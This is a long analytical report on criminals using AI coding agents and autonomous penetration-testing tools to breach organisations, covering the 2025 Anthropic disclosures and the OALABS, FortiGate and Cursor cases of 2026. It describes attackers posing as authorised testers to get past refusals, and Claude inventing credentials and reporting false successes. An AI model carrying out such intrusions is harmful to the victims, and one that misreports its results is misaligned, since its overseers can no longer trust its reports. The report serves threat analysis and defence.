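# Criminal use of autonomous AI penetration-testing agents against organisations

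## What an autonomous penetration-testing agent is, and how criminal use comes to light

An autonomous penetration-testing agent is a program that uses an AI model to look for weaknesses in an organisation's computer systems and break in through them. A person sets the target and goal, and the agent chooses its own steps. Developers make these agents for security professionals, who use them with the system owner's permission. Since 2025 criminals have also used them, along with ordinary AI coding assistants, to do much of the work of breaking into organisations, often many at a time. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a thief of card details who ran three freely available agents against hundreds of shops. In this report, an operator is the person who sets the agents' targets and goals, and a campaign is a connected series of attacks by one operator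 or group.

### Tests, intrusions and the tools they share

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The same work without permission is a crime. Testers deliberately use nearly the same techniques as criminals. In the US government's catalogue of security controls, the entry that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes as *NIST 800-53 CA-8* describes a penetration test as an attempt to "duplicate the actions of adversaries".

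A criminal intrusion has five broad stages. First, the attacker finds targets, usually by searching for organisations whose systems have a weakness worth trying. Second, the attacker gets in through that weakness or with a stolen password. Third, the attacker moves from the first machine towards the accounts and systems that hold something of value, which investigators call lateral movement. Fourth, the attacker takes data or locks it so that its owner cannot use it. Finally, the attacker makes money by committing fraud, selling the data or demanding a ransom.

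A tester carries out much of this process but stops before the point where a criminal would take money. According to IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing*, testers start by defining the scope and getting authorisation, and they finish with a written report that recommends repairs. Permission comes from a contract and isn't built into the software, so an open-source tool works equally well for someone without a contract. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) searched the internet for unprotected control panels of Cairn, one of the three tools in Sela's case. More than 20 of the panels probably belonged to criminals. A considerable number of others appeared to belong to legitimate red teams, the professionals whom companies hire to attack them, and these teams had also left their clients' weaknesses publicly visible.

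### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI in the criminal underground, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how it can be made to act. Developers first train the model to write requests, such as a request to read or save a file, in a fixed form alongside its ordinary output. A second program then finds these requests, carries them out and feeds the relevant material back to the model. Running the two in a loop produces an agent, which is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and acting on the results. The second program is called the harness, or sometimes scaffolding. Besides tools, it gives the model a memory and a list of tasks.

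Cairn is a good example because its design is simple. As Snorre explains it, the operator gives each project a starting point and a goal. The software then tracks facts, which are what the agents have discovered, and intents, which are the steps they will try next. Every fact goes onto a shared board that all the project's agents can read, and the operator can add hints. The work branches out from the starting point until one branch reaches the goal, though many branches never do. None of this is specific to hacking, and Snorre calls Cairn a general problem-solving engine that people happen to use for penetration testing.

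Attackers automated their work long before language models existed. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), older tools mostly ran through a predefined sequence, and a person had to rewrite the rules when circumstances changed, whereas an agent makes a plan and revises it as results come in. Agents also tend to fail at this planning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the main failures of offensive agents were planning errors and loss of context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar problems: issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of how far the operation has got, and being unable to recover from simple mistakes without human help.

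A harness with a good memory and task list can make up for some of this, and there is evidence that the harness matters a good deal. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares users whom Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious activity. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the highest possible risk score, yet it had used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of users in the medium-risk band. The group stood out because it had built a harness to chain those techniques together. This is a single case, scored under Anthropic's own system, but it suggests that counting techniques is a poor way to recognise a dangerous operator.

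A developer's control over the model inside the harness depends on who runs it. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and customers usually reach it only through its developer's service. The developer measures use in tokens, which are small units of text. It can train the model to decline certain requests, and it can close a customer's account. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a person with suitable hardware can use one without anyone else's service. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that attackers can turn to open models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less.

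In practice the separation is less clear, because criminals often rent open-weight models as well. In 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced an attacker who used the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own service. Sela's operator paid through a model router, a service that passes requests to many developers' models through one account. In both cases the criminal's requests went through a company, which would not happen with a private copy of the model.

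### Degrees of autonomy

Writers on security use the word "autonomous" loosely. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) warns that organisations which deploy merely automated tools under that name may cut human oversight just when they most need it. For describing crimes, a scale of four steps is enough:

1. Advice. The AI explains things or writes code, and the operator carries out the attack.
2. Step-by-step direction. The agent acts on the target itself, but the operator orders each move.
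3. Action between decisions. The agent works alone for long stretches, and the operator steps in at a few points.
4. Unattended operation. The operator supplies targets and a goal, and the agents run from there to the result.

Most of the misuse that Guru and colleagues examined was near the advice end. Of the accounts they studied, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes a ransomware group that worked on ten organisations through 28 chat sessions with a commercial coding assistant. This case seems to fit step-by-step direction best.

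The espionage campaign of 2025 is the standard example of AI acting on its own between human decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the developer's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people involved only at critical points. A later operation with hundreds of agents is probably another example. The security firm GreyNoise told SC Media, a trade news site, that the great majority of its tasks were autonomous, "with a handful of perceived human interruptions". Public reports of unattended operation first appeared in 2026. Forlini describes agents that began trying to enter more than 1,200 websites on 25 September and breached about 100 companies, with no further work from the hacker.

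Older assessments should be read with their dates in mind. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could still state that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which covers cases up to late 2025, uses a five-level scale that runs from experiments to campaigns with no human oversight. The report places one contested case at the fourth level and none at the fifth.

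The scale measures who does the work, not whether it succeeds. In the case Unit 42 described, the agent chose which software flaws to try, searched for systems that had them and attempted to break in, but every attempt failed. Working by hand, the same attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 recovered no instructions to the agent after the first task, though the attacker may have given some. A high degree of autonomy is not hard to reach in a laboratory. Of the 47 offensive systems in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, 39 ran largely without human approval, but such systems often work inside sealed test environments.

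How autonomous a campaign looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Sela calls the attacks on retailers almost entirely unattended, which is fair for any one shop, although the operator still typed a few prompts for each.

### Where the evidence comes from

Criminals do not publish their methods, so almost everything known about these campaigns comes from user accounts that AI developers have banned, servers that attackers have left open, investigations by victims, and criminal forums. Each source is incomplete, and they are not all biased in the same direction.

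Developers can see what their own customers ask for. Guru and colleagues extracted 13,873 separate actions from 832 banned accounts, covering March 2025 to March 2026, and no outside investigator could assemble comparable data. But Anthropic selected those 832 from the accounts it had banned because it had enough detail about them. The sample therefore leaves out any account its detectors missed, as well as anyone running an open-weight model elsewhere. These limits matter most for trends. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their score also measures how worrying a case looks and was not meant to predict whether an attack would work.

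Most of the fine detail about the 2026 cases comes from operators' mistakes. The 28 chat sessions with the coding assistant were on a server that the ransomware group had left open to the internet. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from another server, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports a further find, made by the firm SOCRadar at the end of November. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself caused the exposure by making the operator's whole working directory public while carrying out a command from the operator.

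Finds like these are the richest evidence available because they can include target lists, prompts and stolen data. But they over-represent careless operators. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the open panels, and remarked that one assumes such actors know how to secure a dashboard. Competent criminals presumably know how too, so the public record probably understates how skilled the users of these tools are. Even an open server may provide only part of the evidence. Sela's team knew of 105 attack projects that started between 10 and 15 September, but 57 were gone before anyone could analyse them.

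Evidence from servers is also hard to rely on because much of it is the agents' own account of their work. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic's investigators found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", as quoted by the security firm Intel 471. The fabrications included login details that did not work. An investigator who counts every success recorded in a log will therefore overestimate the number of real ones.

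Sela deals with this by separating three grades of evidence: stolen data and tools on the server, break-ins that the team could confirm on the victims' live websites, and the AI's logs and claims. Where only the AI's logs and claims were available, Sela gave them credence, together with records of how the victim's systems had responded, because the stronger evidence had confirmed a substantial part of the AI's claims. This rule is sensible, but the claims that stolen data or an altered website can confirm are mostly about attacks that worked, so their accuracy is little help in judging whether the other claims include false successes. Outside confirmation is stronger evidence, as when Reuters independently identified six of the companies that the ransomware group had attacked.

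Victims' own investigations provide the best evidence of harm. OpenCode, a coding platform that an AI agent attacked in October 2026, could state that the intruders had reached the accounts of 1.4% of its users. The attacker's logs could not have established that figure. Victims learn much less about the attacker. Two days of uninterrupted traffic suggests a machine, but it does not show which model was used or how often a person intervened. Many victims never notice a break-in, and others do not disclose it.

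National response teams can combine reports from many victims, and they have no products to sell. India's team, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorised payments at banks and technology firms, as The Hacker News reported in *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). It is harder to tell whether AI has increased the total number of attacks, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a rise in recorded attacks could reflect either AI assistance or better detection.

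Research on criminal forums gives the most reason for scepticism. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the criminal underground, going back over 15 years, and found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled members used it much as other programmers do, to check errors and look things up, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. This finding is in tension with the case of the low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies, but one such case is compatible with little change among most criminals. The study also appeared in March 2026, before the large campaigns of the summer and autumn, and it does not cover organised crime groups or states.

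A more basic problem with forums is that they record discussion of criminal use rather than the use itself. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* reports a sharp fall in mentions of guides to criminal AI use, and gives people's familiarity with the technology as the likely reason. If so, use could be growing even as discussion declines. An operator whose agent can answer technical questions also has less reason to ask them in public.

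Finally, many of the investigators sell security products. Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025) noted that startups selling AI security tools have an interest in hyping threats. Recorded Future, itself a vendor, counted four announcements of a "first-ever" AI attack or AI malware between July and November 2025. One of them, supposedly the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper. Expel's *AI malware* says that the publishers of a much-cited paper on AI-driven attacks withdrew it after researchers checked its claims, but executives had already used it to justify security spending.

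Vendors' reports are still worth using despite their commercial interest, because they provide almost all of the public record of the 2026 campaigns. That interest is more likely to affect how vendors interpret a recovered server than what they report finding on it. Unit 42 reported that its attacker's autonomous attempts had all failed, which the session logs show. Its judgement that "the margin of failure was narrow" is its own interpretation of those logs, made in a report that recommends several Palo Alto Networks products.

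## The first documented campaigns: data extortion and espionage with Claude in 2025

The detailed public record begins with two disclosures by Anthropic, in August and November 2025. Both concerned Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer and can write programs and carry out commands there. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how misuse had changed over the year. In March, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot as they tried to write malware or phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group had built a system in which the model did most of the hacking.

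### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations in several countries and threatened to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations as potentially affected within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The stolen data included patients' records, bank details, Social Security numbers and documents under US arms-export controls.

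These victims have little in common because the criminal attacked wherever there seemed to be a way in. To find targets, Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems across the internet and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Once inside, Claude looked for the most important machines, collected login details and wrote malicious programs, which it reworked when security software detected them.

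The criminal relied entirely on the threat of exposure and did not lock the victims' systems as a traditional ransomware gang would. Such a threat only works if someone has read the stolen files and knows what would hurt the victim, and Claude did that reading. It used each victim's financial documents to decide how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that cited the victim's own figures and its industry's regulations and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It also planned other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals who appeared in it.

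The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, according to The Japan Times (2025) as well, although Anthropic wrote in its own summary of the case that some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not disclose whether anyone paid, so the demands do not show what the criminal earned. It also does not disclose what the criminal spent on Claude, so the cost per target cannot be estimated.

Anthropic's two accounts of the extortion case differ in how much control they attribute to the human. The criminal set the goal of making money and gave Claude standing instructions on preferred methods and which kinds of target to prioritise. In August, Anthropic played down these instructions as a guide to the user's preferences and stressed that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to enter networks and which data to take. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first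 reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the humans in the extortion case as "very much in the loop", to contrast it with the espionage case. It added that the extortion intrusions had begun from remote-access connections that were already compromised.

The two descriptions can both be true, since a model may choose the method while a person orders each move. But they leave different impressions, and the published evidence is not enough to show which is more accurate. The session summaries and ransom notes Anthropic published are simulations it prepared for the report. On the scale of autonomy set out earlier, the break-ins fit step-by-step direction best. The analysis of stolen data and the writing of ransom notes look closer to action between decisions, because the model could apparently turn stolen files into a finished demand without much help.

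Anthropic stopped the operation by banning the accounts, though a ban does nothing about data that has already been copied. It does not explain how it first noticed the accounts. Afterwards it began developing a classifier (a separate automatic check that flags or blocks prohibited use) for this kind of activity, and it shared technical traces of the attacks with partners. The order of events suggests that its existing checks were not designed for an agent working inside a victim's network.

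### GTG-1002 and the chaining of agents

In November, Anthropic disclosed an operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group seeking intelligence rather than money. It labelled the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal term for groups it observes abusing AI. Although the operation was espionage, it matters to the history of criminal use because it showed how an operator can chain agents together, so that the output of one stage of an intrusion becomes the input of the next.

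The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", or about one target in six if a handful means about five. Some of the coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop, for example, opened its article by reporting a breach of at least 30 organisations.

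The extortionist seems to have reached more victims than the espionage campaign did, despite using a less autonomous system, probably because of the choice of targets. A criminal who will take anybody's data can skip well-defended organisations, whereas a spy who wants a particular ministry or manufacturer has to deal with whatever defences it has. The two totals are therefore very weak evidence about whether greater autonomy makes an attack more likely to succeed.

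The group had built a harness around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the harness split the job into technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude, tracked their findings and moved the operation to its next stage. It did this for several targets in parallel. The attackers posed as legitimate security testers to get Claude to cooperate. They used standard open-source testing tools for most of the technical work and wrote their own code mainly to connect those tools to the model.

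Claude also kept written records of each operation, so an operator could stop and resume days later, or hand over to a colleague, without having to reconstruct what had happened. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first round of spying. Record-keeping is a large part of what allows one person to run many operations without losing track of them.

People stepped in at a few points to choose the targets, approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorise the use of stolen login details to go further into a network, and make the final decision on which data to take and keep. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic put this at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here seems to mean the attack on a single target, since the full report describes Claude as running several campaigns at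 once. If so, the operators may have made dozens of decisions over the whole operation, even though most of the attacks failed and would have needed fewer.

Claude's unreliability made some of this supervision unavoidable. Besides inventing login details, it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. He told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the model had also reported successes where it had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The operators had to check its results, which used up part of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

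These approval points put the operation on the third step of the scale, action between decisions. Graham said the attack "fundamentally required a human operator", but Anthropic elsewhere described it as a large-scale attack executed without substantial human intervention. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity, and human investigators then took over. According to Graham, this happened within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive action. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The group could therefore have kept access to some accounts for more than three weeks.

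At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the group had put considerable resources into hiding its activity. Magaziner thought a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged immediately. But legitimate testers make the same request every day, so such a flag would mostly catch customers doing legitimate work.

### What the 80–90% measures

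The most widely repeated figure from the case is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but Anthropic has not been consistent about what the percentage measures. In its full report, the figure refers to "tactical work", with people supplying the other 10–20% of the total effort. The shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's tasks, and his spoken statement applies it to work that had previously required humans.

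The share of tasks an AI performs differs from its contribution to the operation. Scanning a server and choosing which government to spy on might each count as one task, but they are not equal parts of an espionage operation. A count of tasks will nearly always overstate the AI's role, because routine steps outnumber important decisions.

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person to have ordered each one. Anthropic had first reported thousands of requests per second, but corrected the figure the next day. It also observed that Claude was taking in far more data than it produced as text, and concluded that the model was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

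This speed is good evidence that no one was approving every step. It is not enough to derive a figure of 80 or 90%, and Anthropic did not publish its calculation. Speed is also a weak sign of intelligence in this field, since ordinary scanning programs have long worked faster than any person can type.

Two examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check of the headline figure using working time. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges belong together, and likewise the high ends, the operator supplied about 3–5% of the working time, which would suggest even more autonomy than the headline figure does.

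But the examples are hard to reconcile with the account of Claude's errors, because ten minutes seems too short to properly check several hours of unreliable findings. Either the examples leave out much of the checking, or the group accepted many mistakes.

They also leave out the labour of building the harness, which Klein told CyberScoop was "human intensive" and the hardest part of the entire system. Counting that labour gives a larger human share than counting only what happened after the operator entered a target. Both counts are defensible. The first helps show how much skill the group needed to begin, and the second how much each member could then do.

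Anthropic estimated that one operator with the harness did the work of a team of about ten. Graham called this estimate preliminary and supported it with the 80–90% figure, so the two numbers should not be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

### Doubts from outside, and Anthropic's reply

The November report irritated many security researchers. A security consultant quoted by The Stack summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces such as network addresses and file signatures that defenders use to check whether the same intruder has breached their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told his followers that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them.

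Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of the complaint, since large companies with such agreements could act on the information. But a hospital's security team probably could not, and independent researchers still could not check the case. Anthropic also did not name the victims, so nobody could compare its account with theirs.

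Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar. Anthropic conceded this, and Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods. But this does not clearly count against Anthropic's report. Lawfare's commentary on the case observed that such a group would be expected to use open-source tools. Anthropic's claim was about who operated the tools, and an attack carried out by an AI would be noteworthy even if its tools were ordinary.

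Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but objected that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. They also did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. Klein, in his interview, and Graham, in his testimony, partly addressed the question of human intervention. On the comparison with standard tools, Anthropic offered only its estimate of the ten-person team and did not show how it had reached that estimate.

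The critics seem to have missed a further problem with the evidence. Anthropic's investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the case. This was a sensible way to handle so many logs, but Claude had just been giving its other users false information about the same events. The report does not describe how the investigators checked its work.

Others doubted the whole story. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe the attackers could get more out of the models than everybody else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator who had expressed alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation to their own advantage.

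Anthropic has a commercial interest in being thought to make powerful models, and its report recommends AI for defence. Meta, in turn, competes with Anthropic. But a company inventing a story to flatter itself would be unlikely to choose one in which spies got past its safeguards for up to two weeks and its product made up passwords. Tentler's doubt is also weaker than it looks, because the abilities were unusual at the time but not unique to one group. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT, and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. The campaigns of 2026 have since made it much harder to doubt that agents can work in this way, though they cannot establish what happened in September 2025.

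The attribution to China also drew some scepticism. Anthropic's public evidence consists of technical links to infrastructure, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein said there was more he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be noticed, and suggested that it may have wanted to be seen. Graham's explanation was that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. Neither explanation can be verified from outside, but Graham's requires fewer assumptions.

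Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the statement that announced the hearing. This description is more cautious than Anthropic's boldest claims, and it is fair. The evidence supports long stretches of independent work by the model under a small amount of human control, whether the model did 70% or 95% of the work. The exact percentage is too uncertain to base an argument on.

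The biggest change since then is that getting started takes less effort. The harness took more human effort than any other part of the operation, and it also set GTG-1002 apart in the later study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues. By September 2026, freely available frameworks reproduced much of it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone. It had selected these cases as the most notable, so they do not show how common the practice is among criminals in general. In most of them, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

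## Low-skilled attackers using commercial coding assistants in 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own harness before Claude could do most of the hacking. In the first half of 2026, attackers who seemed far less able got results with largely unmodified coding assistants and other AI services. Their cases partly support the common claim that AI now replaces skill in cybercrime, and are the main evidence for it. AI did technical work that some of these attackers probably could not have done themselves. But it helped much less against well-defended targets, and one of the best-known cases involved an experienced extortionist.

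### One attacker and more than 1,000 sessions

The most detailed case began when an intruder took over a server belonging to a friend of OALABS, a security research group also known as Open Analysis. The intruder used the server to attack others and installed Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on it. The owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because both agents kept their records locally, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* could draw on the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

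OALABS counted at least 14 breached companies. Help Net Security's account of the investigation does not identify the companies or their industries, so it is unclear how well defended they were. It also omits how many companies the attacker failed to breach, so the success rate is unknown. The count comes from session logs and other files on the server, so some of it may rest on the agents' own claims of success.

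The attacker did little of the technical work and typically gave Claude a short, vague instruction to look into a target. Claude then searched for exposed services, identified likely weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected data. After each success it wrote a report on how it had got in and what the stolen data might be worth. In one session it ranked several victims by likely ransom value in a document titled "Goldmine". Codex played only a small part. Much of the work was action between decisions on the scale of autonomy set out earlier.

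The attacker was running a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer, who had used it for designing websites and similar projects. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it two weeks later. The attacker's working directory also held other people's copies of Claude, so stealing them was probably routine. According to HEAL Security, the copies included saved login credentials. If those still worked, the developers were paying for the AI used in the attacks, and the attacker may have spent almost nothing on it. Any ban would also have applied to an innocent customer's account.

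OALABS found ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, nine flagged by Claude and one by Codex. These are formal blocks, so they probably leave out milder reluctance that the models expressed in ordinary text. The attacker posed as an authorised tester, as GTG-1002 had done. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* points out that an agent that accepted this claim could continue through several stages of an intrusion.

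Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. HEAL Security adds that requests aimed at individuals and their families also produced objections. This makes sense, because a professional tester has no reason to ask what a client's files would sell for. But by then the attacker already had the files, and in most cases eventually got an answer. OALABS's researchers also ran into several blocks when they used Claude to build a program for analysing the logs.

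The researchers cite the attacker's vague prompts and carelessness as evidence of low skill. The attacker ran the agents on a machine that somebody else controlled, and used the same agent for personal business that revealed who they were. Neither point is conclusive. An expert might also type short instructions if they were enough, and people who are bad at hiding may still be good at breaking in. The logs also cover only work done with an agent, so we can't tell from them what the attacker could do without one.

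A skilled person would have had many chances over 1,000 sessions to correct the agent or supply a missing technique. OALABS was probably right to conclude that Claude provided much of the structure and technical execution that the attacker appeared to lack. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker earned any money. Claude's dollar figures were estimates for sales and ransoms that may never have happened.

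### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon's security staff found an attacker who reached far more victims with a simpler method. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are Fortinet firewalls that can also let staff connect to an internal network from outside. The attacker reached fewer organisations than devices, because some groups of devices appeared to belong to a single large network or service provider.

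The attacker got in through FortiGate management pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The attacker's programs searched for these pages and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the FortiGate software. Each device's settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker used these to enter internal networks and, in several organisations, to take over the central directory of user accounts. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do to prevent victims from recovering without paying. Amazon does not report any ransom demand or payment.

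This attacker used AI mostly for advice and programming. The attacker used one commercial service to write tools and attack plans, and a second for further suggestions when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker submitted the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems. According to Amazon, the attacker then had to carry out the plans. The case therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale of autonomy, even though it affected hundreds of devices.

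The division of labour also helps explain why the attacker so often failed. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. According to AWS, the attacker could not compile custom attack code, work out why an attempt had failed or find another approach. They repeatedly recorded in their notes that the owner had already repaired the flaw, the necessary connection was closed, or the weakness did not apply to that version of the system. After entering one organisation's network, they concluded that its most important systems were "well-protected". They generally moved on to an easier target when they met good defences.

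Amazon says AI gave the attacker a reach that would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, which seems too strong a claim for the break-ins themselves. Programs that try common passwords on exposed login pages existed long before language models, and one person with ready-made tools could have reached many devices. Amazon offers no comparison with a similar campaign run without AI, so nobody can say how many of the 600 devices were breached because of AI.

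The claim is more convincing for what came afterwards. The attacker had many custom programs, written in several languages, which read the stolen settings, automated connections to victims' networks and sorted the results. Amazon thought so much software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team, but its quality was poor. The reconnaissance tool worked for its immediate purpose but failed in unusual cases, and the attacker seems to have been unable to improve it.

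### The Cursor case and its experienced operator

A group calling itself Aur0ra left 28 chat sessions on an open server. Gambit Security, a Tel Aviv company, found the server and reported in August 2026 that the group had been using Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Coverage of the case gives three different totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) reports that the hackers worked on ten organisations with Cursor. Satter (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack 7 Companies*, reports break-ins at seven or more of those ten. The security company CloudSEK counts at least 20 victims in the server's files, whether or not AI was involved. Both articles say the chats began on 8 April, but Satter says they ended on 21 May and Infosecurity Magazine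 says 26 May.

The six victims that Reuters identified were mostly ordinary mid-sized businesses. They included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors, an Argentine distributor of medicines, a title insurance company in Louisiana and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites.

The hackers used Cursor mainly after they had access to these companies' networks, although headlines about the case suggested that it had broken in. As Infosecurity Magazine explains, they gave the agent a password or an existing route into each network. They then asked it to find out what an account was allowed to do, look for other machines and try to gain wider control. Most of its commands failed the first time. Some worked after several revisions, but others never did. OODA Loop compares the chats to a junior intruder working with a senior engineer on call.

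CloudSEK (2026) examined the rest of the server and describes a very different person. It concluded that a single operator compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July, and gained deep access at 17 of them. The operator wrote custom tools, rebuilt some published attack code and followed much the same procedure at each victim. If Gambit's ten targets are among CloudSEK's 20 or more, the operator got into more than ten organisations with no recorded help from Cursor, although some chats may be missing. CloudSEK also places the use of Cursor in the final weeks of the operator's history, which is hard to reconcile with chats that began on 8 April, but the operator did not depend on Cursor on either dating.

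The Cursor case is weak evidence that AI can replace skill, though it better supports the claim that AI saves skilled people time. Eyal Sela of Gambit estimated that the agent probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to the Reuters text carried by Ya Libnan as *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool* (2026). If taken literally, that would cut a ten-hour job to about seven or eight hours. The estimate was an informal guess, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

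This is also the only one of the three cases with a confirmed payment. CloudSEK used a key recovered from the operator's ransomware to open the record of a negotiation, and it traced the victim's payment through a laundering network. But the operator's attempt on an organisation that another gang had breached about a year earlier failed outright. CloudSEK does not explain why, but the earlier breach may have led the organisation to improve its defences.

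### How much skill AI replaced

Anthropic (2026) wrote in September that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. It described individuals running multi-victim campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The OALABS case supports this as advice to investigators. Attack code written for a particular target used to suggest that the attacker understood it, but now it may only show that the attacker had access to a good model. The attacker's skill can still affect the outcome, even when it no longer shows in the code.

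These attackers could have done much of what they did with AI without it, only more slowly. The Aur0ra operator already knew how to take over a network. The FortiGate attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, so they could probably have done the password guessing without AI. The custom attack code in the OALABS case is the most likely example of work that would have been impossible without AI. The FortiGate attacker's larger collection of programs may be another, though a patient beginner could have assembled some of it from published tools.

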